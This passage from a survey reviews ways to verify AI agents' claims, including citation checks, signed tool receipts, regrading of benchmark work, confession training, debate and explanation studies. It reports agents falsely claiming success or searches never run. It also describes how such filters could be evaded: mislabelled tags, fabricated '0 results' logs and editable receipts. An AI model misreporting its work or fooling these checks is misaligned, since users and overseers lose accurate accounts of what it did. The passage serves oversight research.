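Onweller and colleagues suggest the models lose track of which fact came from which source. Their method may also contribute. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model didn't take from that page. The fact check also fails a sentence if the judge is uncertain. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions before relying on it.

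Citation checks work badly for claims that a search found no matches. If the agent links to the database's search page, the link works and the topic is right, but the page doesn't show the result of the search for this customer, so the claim fails even if it is true. A link that includes the query would solve this, because opening it would repeat the search and show that it returned nothing.

Yin's survey didn't cover citation checks of this kind, but it rated FacTool, which retrieves evidence and has a language model interpret it, between L1 and L2. The same rating seems fair here, since the source is independent of the agent but its reader may not be.

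### Receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a filter that records each tool call as it happens. In the customer's case, it would work as follows:

1. The customer asks about her warranty.
2. The software that runs the agent performs the search and creates a receipt. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of both the query and the output. The software signs it with a secret key.
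3. The language model receives the results and the receipt's ID number, but not the key, so it can't forge a receipt.
4. The model writes its reply and tags each claim with its basis, such as tool output, inference, an outside source or an empty result. It also names the receipt that supports the claim.
5. A verification engine compares the claims with the receipts. For "no matches", it checks that the receipt exists, that the signature is valid and that the number of results is zero.
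6. The customer sees the reply with a label, ranging from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the search had results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
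| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of correct replies. The benchmark contains equal numbers of each type of error, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six individual rates, which is 87%. Both figures are far higher than the 45% of errors caught by asking the model twice and comparing its answers. That method caught 35% of the false reports of an empty search.

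If 80% of an agent's reports of empty searches are true and the 4% false-alarm rate holds for them, a report that passes the filter has a 98% chance of being true. Real errors may be harder to catch than the ones Basu created by replacing the whole reply with a statement that the search had found nothing. A real agent might write that it found "nothing relevant" among 12 results.

The receipt is also less secure than Basu claims. He writes that the signature protects the number of results, but his formula leaves that number out. Someone who could edit the stored receipt could change 3 results to 0 without invalidating the signature. Adding the number to the formula would fix this.

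The receipt can't show whether the agent searched for the right thing, because it stores only a hash of the query, which nobody can turn back into the customer's name. A misspelled search would produce a valid receipt with zero results. To catch this error, the developer would have to keep the query itself and compare it with the request.

Basu acknowledges that the system assumes a cooperative model, because the model tags its own claims. A dishonest model could tag everything as tool output, which would make inferences harder to catch. Claude models followed the tagging instructions about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open models 85%. The engine treats an untagged reply as having no evidence behind it.

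Without the tags, the engine can still detect invented calls, wrong counts and false reports of an empty search, so it can check "I found no matches" without relying on the model's honesty. It does have to rely on that honesty for "she never registered the warranty", which is an inference that a dishonest model could present as something the database showed.

### Comparing a claim of success with the result

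A benchmark with an answer key can test a claim more directly. The filter in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark's own grader on each agent's saved work. A program then searched the agent's last message for a claim of success. If it found one and the new grading showed a failure, the filter marked the claim false. If the grader couldn't run again, the filter left the claim unconfirmed.

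A language model then looked for a concrete defect behind each false claim, such as a missing file or a wrong value. It judged each claim three times, and the majority result counted. The table covers 97 professional tasks. The bottom rows show the three newest models, which the researchers tested later.

| Model | False claims of success | With a concrete defect | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
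| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The filter counts anything less than full success as a failure, even though the benchmark gives partial credit, so some of these claims concern work that was mostly right. In its claims without a concrete defect, Sonnet 4.6 typically stated that every check had passed when its own figures fell short of the requirement. The filter also can't show that an agent knew its claim was false.

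Sediqin and colleagues combined this test with three others, which checked whether regrading reproduced the recorded pass, whether the agent had computed its answer or only written it in, and whether five repeated runs gave the same result. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 did. Only 7 of the 84 passes failed the test for false claims, so it accounted for few of the rejections in that group.

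The filter checked whether an agent had computed its answer by looking for that answer in the output of the agent's commands. The researchers tested this by planting correct answers in runs that the filter had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 planted answers that appeared without any source, but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's own code had written. Similarly, an agent could run a script that prints "0 results" and leave a log that looks like a search that found nothing. A receipt would help because it would identify the tool that produced the output.

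Because the grader uses expert answers, this is an L2 check, the strongest of these filters on Yin's scale. But most real requests have no expert answers to check against. The shop, for example, wouldn't need the agent to search for warranties if it already had a reliable list of them.

### Rewarding an honest report

Developers can also change what a model gains by admitting a fault. OpenAI's confession training, introduced in December 2025, has the model write a separate report on its own answer and rewards that report for honesty alone.

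Suppose the agent never ran the search. If a single score covers everything it writes, it loses credit for the answer by admitting this. With separate rewards for the answer and the report, the admission doesn't lower the answer's score, and an honest report might earn 1 more point. If a grader catches a third of false reports, denying the fault earns 0.67 points on average, compared with 1 for admitting it, so even a fairly weak grader can make honesty the better choice.

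If an admission earns a reward, a false one can earn it too, so the grader still has to tell true admissions from false ones. Receipts or logs would let the grader check admissions as well as denials.

A confession can also reveal something no log contains, for example that the agent guessed the spelling of the customer's name. But a model can only report faults it detects, and the agents in the study by Luo and colleagues missed almost four in ten of their wrong solutions.

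### Marking verified quotations

Another approach keeps every claim and marks the ones that have been checked. An early example is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which two models argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and a judge who couldn't read the story chose between them. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified if it didn't. The researchers instructed the LLM judges to trust only verified quotations.

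With debaters, LLM judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without them. The quotation tool's marks alone can't account for the improvement. When a single model had the same tool and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, LLM judges scored only 54% and human judges 78%.

A verified quotation shows that the words appear in the story, but the debater may have taken them out of context. An opponent can point this out, which may be why judges did better with two debaters.

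An opponent is especially useful for testing a claim that something doesn't exist. No quotation can prove that a database has no matching record, but an opponent can disprove the claim by producing a record that matches. If the opponent has full access and good reason to look, its failure to find a record is some evidence that there isn't one.

### Whether explanations expose mistakes

An agent might add an explanation to its claim, such as "I searched by surname and postcode." Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The gap is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition,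 so explanations may have made no difference.

Explanations helped LLM judges much more. Judges that had to answer immediately were right 55.0% of the time without an explanation and 84.8% with one. When the judges could reason before answering, they were right 85.0% of the time without an explanation and 90.8% with one. Much of the benefit seems to come from having the problem worked through, either in the explanation or by the judge.

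The researchers wanted a measure that a judge couldn't raise by accepting every answer. They divided answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge could tell without the explanation. Their measure, error verifiability, is a judge's accuracy with the explanation, averaged equally over the four groups. A judge that accepts every answer scores 50%, even if 90% of the answers are right.

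More accurate models often scored lower on this measure, mainly because judges had more trouble spotting their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues think that training on preferences makes wrong explanations more convincing. Another possible reason is that better models make only subtle mistakes, which would be harder to spot however the model explained them.

Rewriting explanations in a clearer or more formal style didn't consistently raise error verifiability. But on factual questions, having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each statement and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised it by 2.6 to 8.6 points for three small models. The researchers call the checker an oracle, but by Yin's definition it is external but not independent. One of the three judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same model family as the checker.

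These results suggest that the agent's explanation will do little to help a judge assess the search unless the judge can compare "surname and postcode" with the actual query.

### Claims without records, and honest doubt

None of these filters can check a claim about something that left no trace. If the agent writes "I considered other spellings", a log of tool calls can't confirm it, because considering a spelling requires no tool. Nor can a log confirm "I am certain" or a claim to have searched a system that keeps no records. A confession may reveal that such a claim is false, but only if the model detects and reports the fault.

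A strict filter might delete every claim it can't check, but many of those claims are true. In Basu's test, 71.2% of claims with no tool evidence behind them were right, so deleting them all would remove about five true claims for every two false ones.

A strict filter would also remove honest doubt. Suppose the agent adds, "She may have registered under a previous name." No receipt supports this, so the filter deletes it, and the customer reads only that there were no matches. The reply is now more misleading, although everything left in it is true.

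Some statements of doubt are not worth keeping. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the explanations that models were least confident about so that they sounded uncertain. This helped judges only slightly, and adding doubt to every explanation helped about as much. The models' confidence evidently didn't show which of their answers were likely to be wrong, so a judge would have learned little from general phrases such as "I may be mistaken".

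A developer could let the filter remove vague hedges but keep any statement that names a specific gap in the work, even when no receipt supports it. When the agents in Luo and colleagues' study found an error in their own work, they were usually right. A customer who reads "I did not search the archive" also knows what to ask for next, and a judge with the log can confirm the statement.
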